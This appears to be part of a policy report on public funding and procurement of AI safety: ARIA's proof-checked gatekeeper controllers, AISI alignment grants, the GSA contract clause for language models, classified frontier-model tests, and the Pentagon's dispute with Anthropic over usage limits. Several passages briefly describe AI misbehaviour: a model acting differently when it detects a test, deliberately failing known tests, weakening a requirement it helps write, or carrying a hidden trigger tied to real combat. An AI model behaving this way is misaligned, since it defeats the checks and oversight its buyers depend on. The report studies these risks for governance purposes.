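3. An AI designs a controller, the program that adjusts the power stations, and produces a proof that the controller meets the requirement in the model.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the controller runs only if the proof is valid. A simpler backup controller can take over if something goes wrong.

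This depends on proofs that are much easier to check than to find. A University of Birmingham team, one of many listed on the website of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, works on one kind of proof, called a supermartingale certificate. The certificate gives every possible state of the grid a score of zero or more, and every blackout a score of at least 1. The score can rise or fall while the controller runs, but its average after the next step must never be higher than its current value.

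Suppose the grid starts with a score of 0.001. If the chance of a blackout were above one in 1,000, the average score would rise above 0.001, because each blackout has a score of at least 1. The rule forbids that, so the chance is at most one in 1,000, however long the controller runs. Finding suitable scores may take an enormous search, but an AI can do it, and nobody needs to trust the AI because the checker tests the result.

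The guarantee covers only the model, so if the engineers left out heatwaves that disable several lines at once, a valid proof offers no protection against one. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan as of May 2026, Nora Ammann accepts that what people then most need to audit is the requirement and the assumptions behind it. ARIA is paying for tools to help them do this, and for ways to spot measurements that don't fit the model.

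### Who received the money

ARIA originally divided the programme into three technical areas.

| Area | Original plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for writing models and checking proofs | Expanded |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit to build AI that uses the tools | Cancelled |
| Applications | Safe AI for power grids, clinical trials and similar uses | Mostly redirected to cybersecurity |

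The tools area includes 22 theory projects, some at universities such as Edinburgh, Pisa and Tallinn and others run by independent researchers. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems would write models, requirements and proofs. A funding notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offered another £14.2 million to three to six teams of software developers, with ARIA paying up to 100% of their costs. ARIA also funds six teams in fields such as law and economics to study questions like who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

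Nine teams worked on applications in the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Oxford researchers led two of them.

Work on the tools is open source or permissively licensed by default, so outsiders can use and change it regardless of who owns the copyright. Application teams may keep some of their work private. Ammann expects that selling products could help spread the method and attract investment.

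As a condition of the machine-learning funding, ARIA wanted the recipient to be a non-profit with strong governance and security. These requirements were the closest the programme came to choosing who would build an AI system and how that organisation should be run. ARIA offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to develop full proposals.

### Why ARIA changed the plan

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

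ARIA had hoped that working gatekeepers would help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind such checks, but Ammann now considers a timely international agreement less likely. In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the programme's next phase of applications in areas such as power grids, because progress in AI had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. If attackers can download such a model, a gatekeeper on another company's model does little to stop them.

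The programme now concentrates on making society harder to attack, beginning with cybersecurity. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, points to HACMS, an American military research programme that built software with formally verified parts, which withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA. Proofs were very expensive for the makers of A1 systems in the 1980s, and Ammann acknowledges that the effort still rises steeply with a system's size. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of the proof work.

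Dalrymple's favourite test case was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now send data over the internet that once went through dedicated wires. Innovate UK Business Connect lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a security-critical component. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and another group will attack what they build.

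The programme runs until the end of 2027, and by late 2026 it had delivered mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven of the theory projects as closed by September. HASH, a start-up, had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and was working with companies to test products. ARIA was still building the toolkit, and a gatekeeper controlling a real power grid was still only an idea.

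An agency that had ordered a gatekeeper under an ordinary purchase contract might have struggled to change its plans this quickly. But ARIA gave up the goal of changing how companies deploy powerful AI, the part of the programme closest to what Naudé and Dimitri wanted.

### Sixty grants for alignment research

Alignment research studies how to build AI that follows human intentions and stays under human control. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, ARIA, several charities and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes.

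The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Applicants first described a problem, proposed their own deliverables and gave a rough budget. Reviewers judged whether each project was relevant, feasible, original and likely to produce something usable, and whether the team could carry it out. They shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team was then due to spend four weeks improving its proposal with an expert, before a panel that didn't include that expert assessed it. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also lets each funder score proposals by its own criteria, so an AI company that contributes may have some say in which safety research its money supports.

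AISI funded 60 projects, at an average of roughly £450,000 each. One, at LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of incentives to study how to control AI systems, including what the systems should remember or forget.

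A Stanford project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli would change the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training to improve its results. Current optimisers can produce strong models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein helped develop an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. She and Ganguli will test whether it makes training more predictable at a useful scale, and whether they can steer training towards safer solutions.

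Projects last one year by default, and some up to two, so it is too early to expect many results. It is also unclear how long the effort will continue. AISI initially planned to open another round in summer 2026, but later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### How a grant differs from a purchase

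A buyer specifies what it wants and can refuse to pay if the product fails its test. With a grant, the researcher proposes the work and usually publishes the result instead of delivering a product to an official. ARIA's standard letter for basic research grants describes the work as having no "particular application or use in view".

The difference is smaller in practice. Under AISI's *How to apply*, researchers normally receive money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. AISI also reviews the final report to see whether the researchers achieved the agreed outcomes. Researchers can't negotiate the standard terms for government-funded projects, but DSIT, AISI's parent department, notes that other funders may use different agreements.

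A funder can require Silverstein and Ganguli to test their optimiser, but not guarantee that it works, because the research is meant to find out whether it does. The funder has even less power over OpenAI or Google, which are not parties to the Stanford grant and don't have to use the result.

Britain does buy AI research for its own use through another programme, Sovereign AI, which has £180 million for this. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two contracts on 2 December. Doubleword will receive £2 million to give the government access to leading open-weight models on British computers, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Arondite will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces switch between AI models without replacing the systems around them. Both companies keep their intellectual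 property.

The government is using these contracts to buy lower costs and flexibility, not safety research. Arondite's software could still help a government that wants safety conditions, because a buyer that can switch models easily is freer to reject a supplier that refuses those conditions. It would also make it easier to drop a supplier whose own limits the government dislikes.

ARIA's cybersecurity awards fall between a grant and a purchase. Each team must prove that a working component has stated security properties, and testers' attacks on the component serve as a kind of acceptance test. But no ministry or water company has to buy the component, even if it passes.

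### Can the method reach a general-purpose model?

Sceptics doubt that mathematical guarantees can cover a model that does almost anything its users ask. A guarantee for a chatbot that answers questions about medicine, law and family quarrels would require a mathematical model of its users and much of the world they live in. The lack of a definition of harm, which rules out an A1-style proof, is also an obstacle here, and even supporters of alignment research recognise it. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, advises the Alignment Project. In a statement published by AISI, he says that its general goals are simple to state but that making them concrete will take much more research.

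The size of neural networks is another problem. Ammann accepts that a conventional proof may not be achievable even for a network that controls a power grid, a much narrower job than a chatbot's. ARIA is therefore interested in certificates like the one with scores.

ARIA's approach is to check what a general-purpose model produces for a particular job, without proving anything about the model itself. Even if the model is unreliable or behaves differently when it detects a test, the checker will reject any controller that lacks a valid proof. This approach suits power grids and firewalls but doesn't help much with conversation, where there is no agreed requirement to check. A proof also doesn't rule out harmful software, because a program that meets its specification can still be a weapon.

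The method also does not remove the need for alignment. Ammann writes that the benefit from AI depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, and lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. An AI that helps write both the proof and the requirement could weaken the requirement, and the checker would not detect the change.

### From a published method to a product

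There is little sign so far that a frontier developer has adopted a method from either programme. The best evidence of interest is a $7.5 million grant that OpenAI announced for the Alignment Project, though OpenAI did not promise to use the research it funds. It said that no single organisation can make AGI safe and that independent researchers should pursue ideas outside the leading laboratories.

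Some of the results will be hard to use without a large developer. Only companies that train frontier models could train one with Silverstein and Ganguli's optimiser, and they would have to replace a procedure that already gives them strong models. OpenAI notes that research needing frontier models and a lot of computing power is difficult for outsiders. The Alignment Project offers its researchers cloud computing, which should help with experiments but won't let them decide how a company trains its next model.

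Dalrymple expects AI companies to want ARIA's toolkit for a different reason. They need difficult tasks for training new models, and a proof checker gives a reward that is hard to win by cheating, since a proof must cover every case, not just those in a test. Adoption for training could spread quickly because it would make the companies' models more capable. But public money meant for safety would then be helping the leading developers advance, a smaller version of the problem with Naudé and Dimitri's second prize.

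Neither programme reduces the number of teams racing to build AGI. Most of the researchers aren't trying to build it, so paying them adds few competitors, although LawZero is developing its own AI system. ARIA's single award for machine learning would probably have added another developer, and £18 million would not have persuaded an existing laboratory to stop.

The programmes do much better on transparency, at least for the research they fund. Anyone will be able to inspect ARIA's tools, though this reveals nothing about a private company's unreleased models. A proof that outsiders could check without seeing the supplier's secrets would be more useful to buyers, but Ammann includes this among the problems still to solve. With such a proof, an agency could verify a safety property without asking for a model's weights, which suppliers are reluctant to share. The agency would also need assurance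 that the proof applied to the version of the system it had received.

A government can require these methods in its contracts instead of waiting for developers to adopt them voluntarily. If a verified firewall withstood its attackers, for instance, a ministry could require one of equal strength in its next contract for a power or water system. ARIA asks its cybersecurity applicants how they would get their work into wide use, and they could answer much more easily if a public customer had that requirement.

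## The US government's standard clause for buying language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for federal contracts that involve large language models. The final version, numbered 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October after two drafts and two rounds of public comment. The drafts show how a president's policy became a set of contract terms, and which terms suppliers managed to change.

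### From the White House to a contract

In autumn 2024, under President Biden, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to take particular care when buying AI that could affect people's rights or safety. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced that guidance with a version that put more weight on a competitive market and told agencies to favour AI made in the United States.

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two "unbiased AI principles" for the language models that agencies buy. Models should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and they should be neutral tools that don't slant their answers towards ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion. In its December 2025 memo M-26-04, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to apply the principles mostly by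 asking suppliers for documents.

GSA then had to write terms that a supplier could sign. It used a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its own purchasing regulations before it completes a formal rulemaking. A July memo from GSA (2026) allows such deviations to add language that an executive order or an OMB memo requires. A deviation can therefore put a president's policy into contracts quickly, and GSA can rescind it just as quickly.

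### The March draft and its ban on refusals

GSA published the first public draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. It gave the government a licence to use a supplier's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The government had just ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over similar wording in military contracts, according to a note by the law firm Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

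Suppose an agency wanted to build profiles of named people from their public social media posts, and the supplier's acceptable use policy forbade it. Under the draft clause, the supplier could not have used a filter to block this work if it was lawful. But the draft also said that suppliers did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a refusal that came from the model's training could apparently stay. A supplier determined to keep a limit would therefore have had a reason to train it into the model, even though the clause was meant to remove such limits.

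An agency and a supplier could agree to change the licence for a particular order, but not the paragraph on neutrality, which required the supplier to make "commercial efforts" to follow both unbiased AI principles. If an agency ended the contract because the supplier had broken those principles, the supplier had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs.

The draft was harsher on neutrality than the order it was based on, because it left out two protections. The order let developers encode ideological judgements that users asked for or could readily see, and it gave suppliers a reasonable time to fix a breach before they owed anything.

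It also banned foreign AI systems, including any component that a non-American entity had made, developed or controlled. The ban would have left the government with fewer suppliers without reducing the number of developers, since foreign labs could still sell to other customers.

### What suppliers changed

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and received more than 75 comments on it. The table shows how the main terms moved.

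| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for AI capabilities | Any in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Screened according to risk | Screening terms need not pass down to fully open models |
| Ideology | Both unbiased AI principles | Principles kept | Mostly removed, with a duty of factual accuracy left |
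| Companies bound | Contractor answers for every provider | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Supplier's decommissioning costs | "Reasonable" | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

Suppliers complained most about being held responsible for other companies' models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explains that most contractors use or integrate a model somebody else built. These contractors can't guarantee that the model is neutral or stop the developer's staff from reading what users type. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything those models do, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will,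 2026), an article on the trade news site FedScoop.

Nvidia had the opposite worry and argued that the clause would shut open models out of federal contracts. Under the June draft, duties could pass down to a company that had only published a model for anyone to download and had no dealings with the government, and such a company could not comply. Nvidia proposed that duties follow the data instead of the model's author, and GSA adopted the proposal.

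The coalition also objected to the government's claim to own everything a model produced under a contract. If a consultancy connected its private database of construction costs to a chatbot for an agency, the chatbot's answers would contain some of the consultancy's figures, and under the June draft the government would own those answers outright. Under the final clause, the government does not own the underlying private data. The clause also protects material that a contractor develops independently after the contract begins, as the coalition had asked.

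GSA rejected other requests. The coalition wanted a broader exemption for commercial products with AI features, but the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled office software. Palantir wanted the whole rule withdrawn and argued that GSA had no authority to make it. Some companies warned that they might look for government work outside GSA's contracts. In an earlier submission, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) had said that heavy burdens could drive suppliers out of the federal market.

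### The clause in force

According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an agent or a product in which a language model is a material feature, and the model receives or produces government data. The clause is automatically removed from a contract if the supplier uses AI only on its own internal systems. It therefore does not bind a company that drafts its progress reports with a chatbot, as long as nobody in government uses the chatbot.

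Where the clause applies, it overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service. The contractor has to tell the government within 72 hours of a material violation. It must also make "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, and impose the clause on any that design, develop, deploy or run a model that processes government data.

Much of the clause protects that data. Cloud hosts, support staff and similar providers may have access only as far as the contract requires. GSA also added a category called government usage context, meaning records that reveal how the government works. A list of when an agency's analysts queried a model about one country might qualify, even without the questions. According to a technology consultant's blog post, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the supplier must delete the government's data and anything custom-made from it, including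 fine-tuned weights, when the contract ends.

The ban on refusals appears to be gone, although the evidence is indirect. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed a narrower licence in the June draft. Neither Zava nor Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, mentions the ban in describing the final text. Its removal would matter because the clause overrides only supplier policies that conflict with it. If the clause contains neither a licence for every lawful purpose nor a ban on refusals, a supplier's rule against profiling citizens may not conflict with it and could stand.

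Contractors don't have to pass the clause's foreign-control terms down to the developer of a fully open model, which is one whose architecture, weights, code and data anyone can inspect. This exception doesn't cover models released with only their weights. Europe's Prelude 9B, which was released with its training data and code, would probably qualify. The exception is a small reward for transparency, and a frontier developer is unlikely to publish its training data to get it.

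### How far the duties reach into a model

The only duty that clearly concerns the model's design requires the contractor to make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to give accurate and objective answers to factual questions and to acknowledge uncertainty. For instance, if sources disagree on how many people died in an earthquake, the model should tell the user so. Private customers want this too, so it will be hard to know whether the clause has made any model more truthful.

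The duty can also fall on a company with no control over training. Suppose an integrator downloads an open-weight model and runs it for an agency on its own servers. The developer never handles the government's data, so it isn't a subcontractor under the clause. The integrator can adjust the model's instructions, add filters or choose another model, but it probably can't afford to train a new one. Basing duties on who handles the data makes sense for protecting data, but it works less well for influencing design because the company that made the design decisions may be outside the contract. The clause applies most directly to a frontier developer when the developer hosts the model itself.

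More of the duties concern how the supplier configures the service for government. For example, if an agent works through several steps, the supplier must provide a summary of the agent's recorded actions and the sources it consulted. The clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Zava notes that if this feature doesn't exist when the contract begins, the supplier can make best efforts to develop it.

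The supplier must also make best efforts to let the government run its own automated tests on the system that officials use. This addresses the problem faced by the FEMA programme that could not require any testing after placing its order. It also improves on the Orange Book, whose ratings covered one frozen version, because an agency can repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

But there is no published pass mark. GSA's March draft gave the government ownership of its benchmarks and did not require it to show them to the supplier. Secret tests are harder to cheat on, but they also make it hard for a developer to design for the buyer's standard.

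The remaining duties only require disclosure. If a supplier identifies a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less truthful, it has seven days to tell the government. This may be the clause's most useful term for a buyer worried about safety, because developers can change a model without changing its name. But the seven days start only when the supplier identifies the change, so officials may already have been using the weaker version for weeks.

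Before replacing a model, the contractor must also make reasonable efforts to let the government try the successor alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If an outside developer controls the timing, the contractor need only forward the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the new model once it is available. An agency that dislikes the successor can look for another supplier, but the trial period gives it no right to keep the old model running.

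The government's strongest remedy is that it can suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft had tied suspension to fixing performance problems. The financial penalty is weaker. If an agency ends a $2 million order for cause, the supplier owes at most $500,000 towards decommissioning. The cap would be 25 cents on a $1 order, the price at which OpenAI offered each agency a year of ChatGPT through GSA in 2025.

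### Whose idea of neutrality?

Trump justified the 2025 order by arguing that a model which puts ideology ahead of accuracy is unreliable. One of his examples was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and of America's founders. He also argued that the government should hesitate to regulate how private models behave, but had a duty not to buy models that sacrificed truth to ideology. This is a reasonable position for a customer, since an official who asks for a picture of the Founding Fathers presumably wants one that looks like them, and a company that disagrees can sell to other buyers.

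Critics mostly accept that a buyer may test for bias, but they object to the wording and to who will interpret it. The final clause drops the list of unbiased AI principles but still lets the government assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. If an official asks about flood insurance and the model mentions climate change, readers will disagree about whether the mention is relevant science or unsolicited ideology.

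Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar, said the headline's "Hallelujah" because she was pleased to see most of the principles go. She thinks GSA's changes reflect how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and as a contract term. The executive order still binds agencies, so GSA could not drop the requirement entirely, and suppliers must still provide documents about the principles on request. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, worries that an official could use the remaining language to pressure a supplier. But he told FedScoop that the shorter version leaves less room for political use and strikes a better balance.

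A future president with other priorities could use the same clause without rewording it. The clause allows tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor the government chooses. An administration closer to the Biden-era guidance could test for discrimination against job applicants, and one worried about catastrophic risk could test whether a model helps users make nerve agents. Naudé and Dimitri imagine a public buyer with good ethical judgement, but a contract gives the same power to a buyer with bad judgement. Elections can also change the buyer's values much faster than a developer can redesign a model.

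Suppliers might therefore be wise to avoid building any one administration's preferences deeply into a model. It is cheaper to meet those preferences with instructions and filters for government users, which the supplier can remove after an election. This protects other customers from the government's politics, but it also makes lasting safety requirements harder to achieve through purchasing.

### Secret tests for frontier models

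GSA's clause covers the language models that agencies use, however capable they are. A separate arrangement covers the most capable models before release. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified assessment of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced computer security work.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a small group of national security officials develops the tests and decides what level of skill makes a system a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for access to any such model for up to 30 days. The developer can then give early access to "trusted partners", including companies that run critical infrastructure.

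Participation is voluntary, which suggests that a developer can decline and still sell to agencies. But the government may have some influence over developers without writing any condition into a contract, if they believe their federal sales are at risk. In August the White House was working with AI companies on confidential safety measures, and the companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts, according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, a report for the news site Defense One. Members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

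Outsiders can judge little of this, because the order has no public definition of a covered frontier model and there are no published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The federation thinks this weakens the scheme's credibility, because nobody outside can catch mistakes. It recommends giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on AI companies for money, and asking the US standards institute, NIST, to publish the criteria for partners. An extra assessor would take time, but the federation considers the delay manageable because these centres already have secure buildings and technical staff.

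The secrecy has a purpose, since a public list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA might help attackers, and a developer that knew the tests could train a model to fail them on purpose. But the NSA's computer security centre used public criteria in the 1980s, so any company could read what an A1 system needed before designing one. Today a developer may learn the threshold in confidence, but a university or small company outside the scheme can't design for it.

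The reviews also leave out models that anyone can download. White House officials said in August that the government would check only closed models for security risks for now, Will reports. In a letter defending open-weight models, signed in July, Nvidia and more than 230 other companies argued that closed models aren't inherently safe either, since they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

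GSA published its drafts of the clause, so companies and campaigners could see which of their objections had worked, but tests under the clause may be much less visible. If an agency suspended a model after running its own benchmarks, the supplier might not learn which questions the model had failed, and the public might not hear about the test.

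## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The ban on refusals in GSA's March draft resembled a policy from January 2026, when the Pentagon told its officials to buy AI only on terms that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic, whose models the military already used, refused to give up two limits on their use. The government then tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors.

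### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), and most of the facts it sets out are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic later made a version for national security work, Claude Gov, and received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

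Anthropic had already relaxed its usage policy for the Pentagon to permit uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy memo giving officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Tillipman notes that Hegseth also used the memo to tell the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. She thinks this could cover refusals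 built into a model as well as restrictions in a contract.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft terms by email from December to March. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

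### Two designations under two laws

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that supplied food to an army base from using Claude to write its invoices.

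The formal papers came on 3 March and relied on two laws.

| | 2011 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
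| Result | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Either law lets the Pentagon exclude a company as a direct supplier or as a subcontractor. An official must first find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Michael wrote the four-page justification while he was still negotiating with Amodei. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for a role in approving operations, took the dispute to the press and questioned a use of Claude during active fighting. But on 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

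### What OpenAI signed

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Tillipman reports that the two sides had negotiated for only a few days, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal was rushed. The extracts OpenAI published allow any lawful use and address surveillance and autonomous weapons by citing existing laws and Pentagon policies.

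Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. On 2 March Altman announced an amendment under which, consistent with applicable laws, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

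Tillipman finds two weaknesses in the amendment. The phrase about applicable laws may commit the government only to obeying laws that it interprets itself. The word "intentionally" may exclude information about Americans that the system produces while doing another task. Suppose analysts ask a model to map a foreign spy's contacts, and the map includes thousands of Americans. The government could say that it was studying the spy and did not intend to watch the Americans.

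Under Anthropic's wording, the company could object that the map was mass surveillance even if the law allowed it. Under OpenAI's, the company would have to argue that the government had misread the law, after the government had already acted on its own reading. A company with a stronger written prohibition may still have no way to enforce it.

| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
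| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with applicable laws |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Existing law and Pentagon policy apply |
| Who interprets the limit | Anthropic wanted a say | Mainly the government |
| What the company can do technically | It can't see the military's prompts or switch off an installed model | OpenAI says it monitors use in its own cloud and can update filters |

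OpenAI seems to have accepted weaker contract wording while keeping stronger technical controls. Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Outsiders can't easily judge whether he is right, because the published terms don't specify what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. Altman told employees he hoped good models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests that he relies more on the government's patience than on a contractual right.

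### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She struck down the designation under the 2011 law and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and barred the agencies that had acted on Trump's order from enforcing it. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal.

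The 2011 law covers "an adversary" who might subvert a system. Lin read this as referring to covert acts such as hacking, but Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She also found no evidence for the claim that Anthropic could interfere with an operation. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't see what users ask, change the model or shut it down. Any new version must first pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud providers.

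During the case, the government dropped its claim about shutdowns and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version of Claude. Testing can't completely rule this out, since a developer could in principle train a model to behave well until it recognised a real battle. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The worry about hidden behaviour therefore applies to every AI supplier, and the government's distrust was the only part of its argument specific to Anthropic.

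The Pentagon also made procedural errors. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the negotiator, wrote this one. The law requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they wouldn't work, but Hegseth didn't discuss any in his letters.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. As evidence she cited Hegseth's public complaint about the company's "arrogance", the passages about the press in Michael's memo, and the timing of the measures, which came a day after Amodei's public refusal. The timing seems weaker evidence than the memo. Hegseth had set the deadline two days before Amodei's refusal, whereas the memo lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation.

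### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

The challenge to the designation under the 2018 law went directly to the appeals court in Washington, D.C. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, and gave this concern more weight than the financial harm to one company.

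Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, then upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed.

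The two courts describe these events differently. Lin describes only one refusal, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In what seems to be the overseas case, an Anthropic executive made a remark to a Pentagon software supplier, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to the operation.

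Lin focused on the written usage policy, while Katsas relied partly on refusals built into the model. If Katsas's reasoning stands, a developer that builds ethical limits into a model, as Naudé and Dimitri recommend, also gives a hostile buyer a reason to exclude that developer. The ruling permits such an exclusion but doesn't require it, so a buyer that wanted the limits could still choose the developer.

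Katsas rejected the speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not on its support for AI regulation. He also held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had given it a fair chance to respond. The 2018 law lets an agency delay notice in an urgent case. In its brief to the court, Anthropic (2026) says that it received the notice on 4 March but did not receive the formal determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

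Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the summary of her opinion in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), the 2018 law concerns suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate a product, and its history is about hostile states, not contractors who openly enforce their own terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed the other way. The 2018 law's broader wording supports the majority, since it uses "any person" where the older law uses "an adversary". But both laws list sabotage and malicious functions first, which makes it less natural to read "otherwise manipulate" as covering a restriction the supplier has announced.

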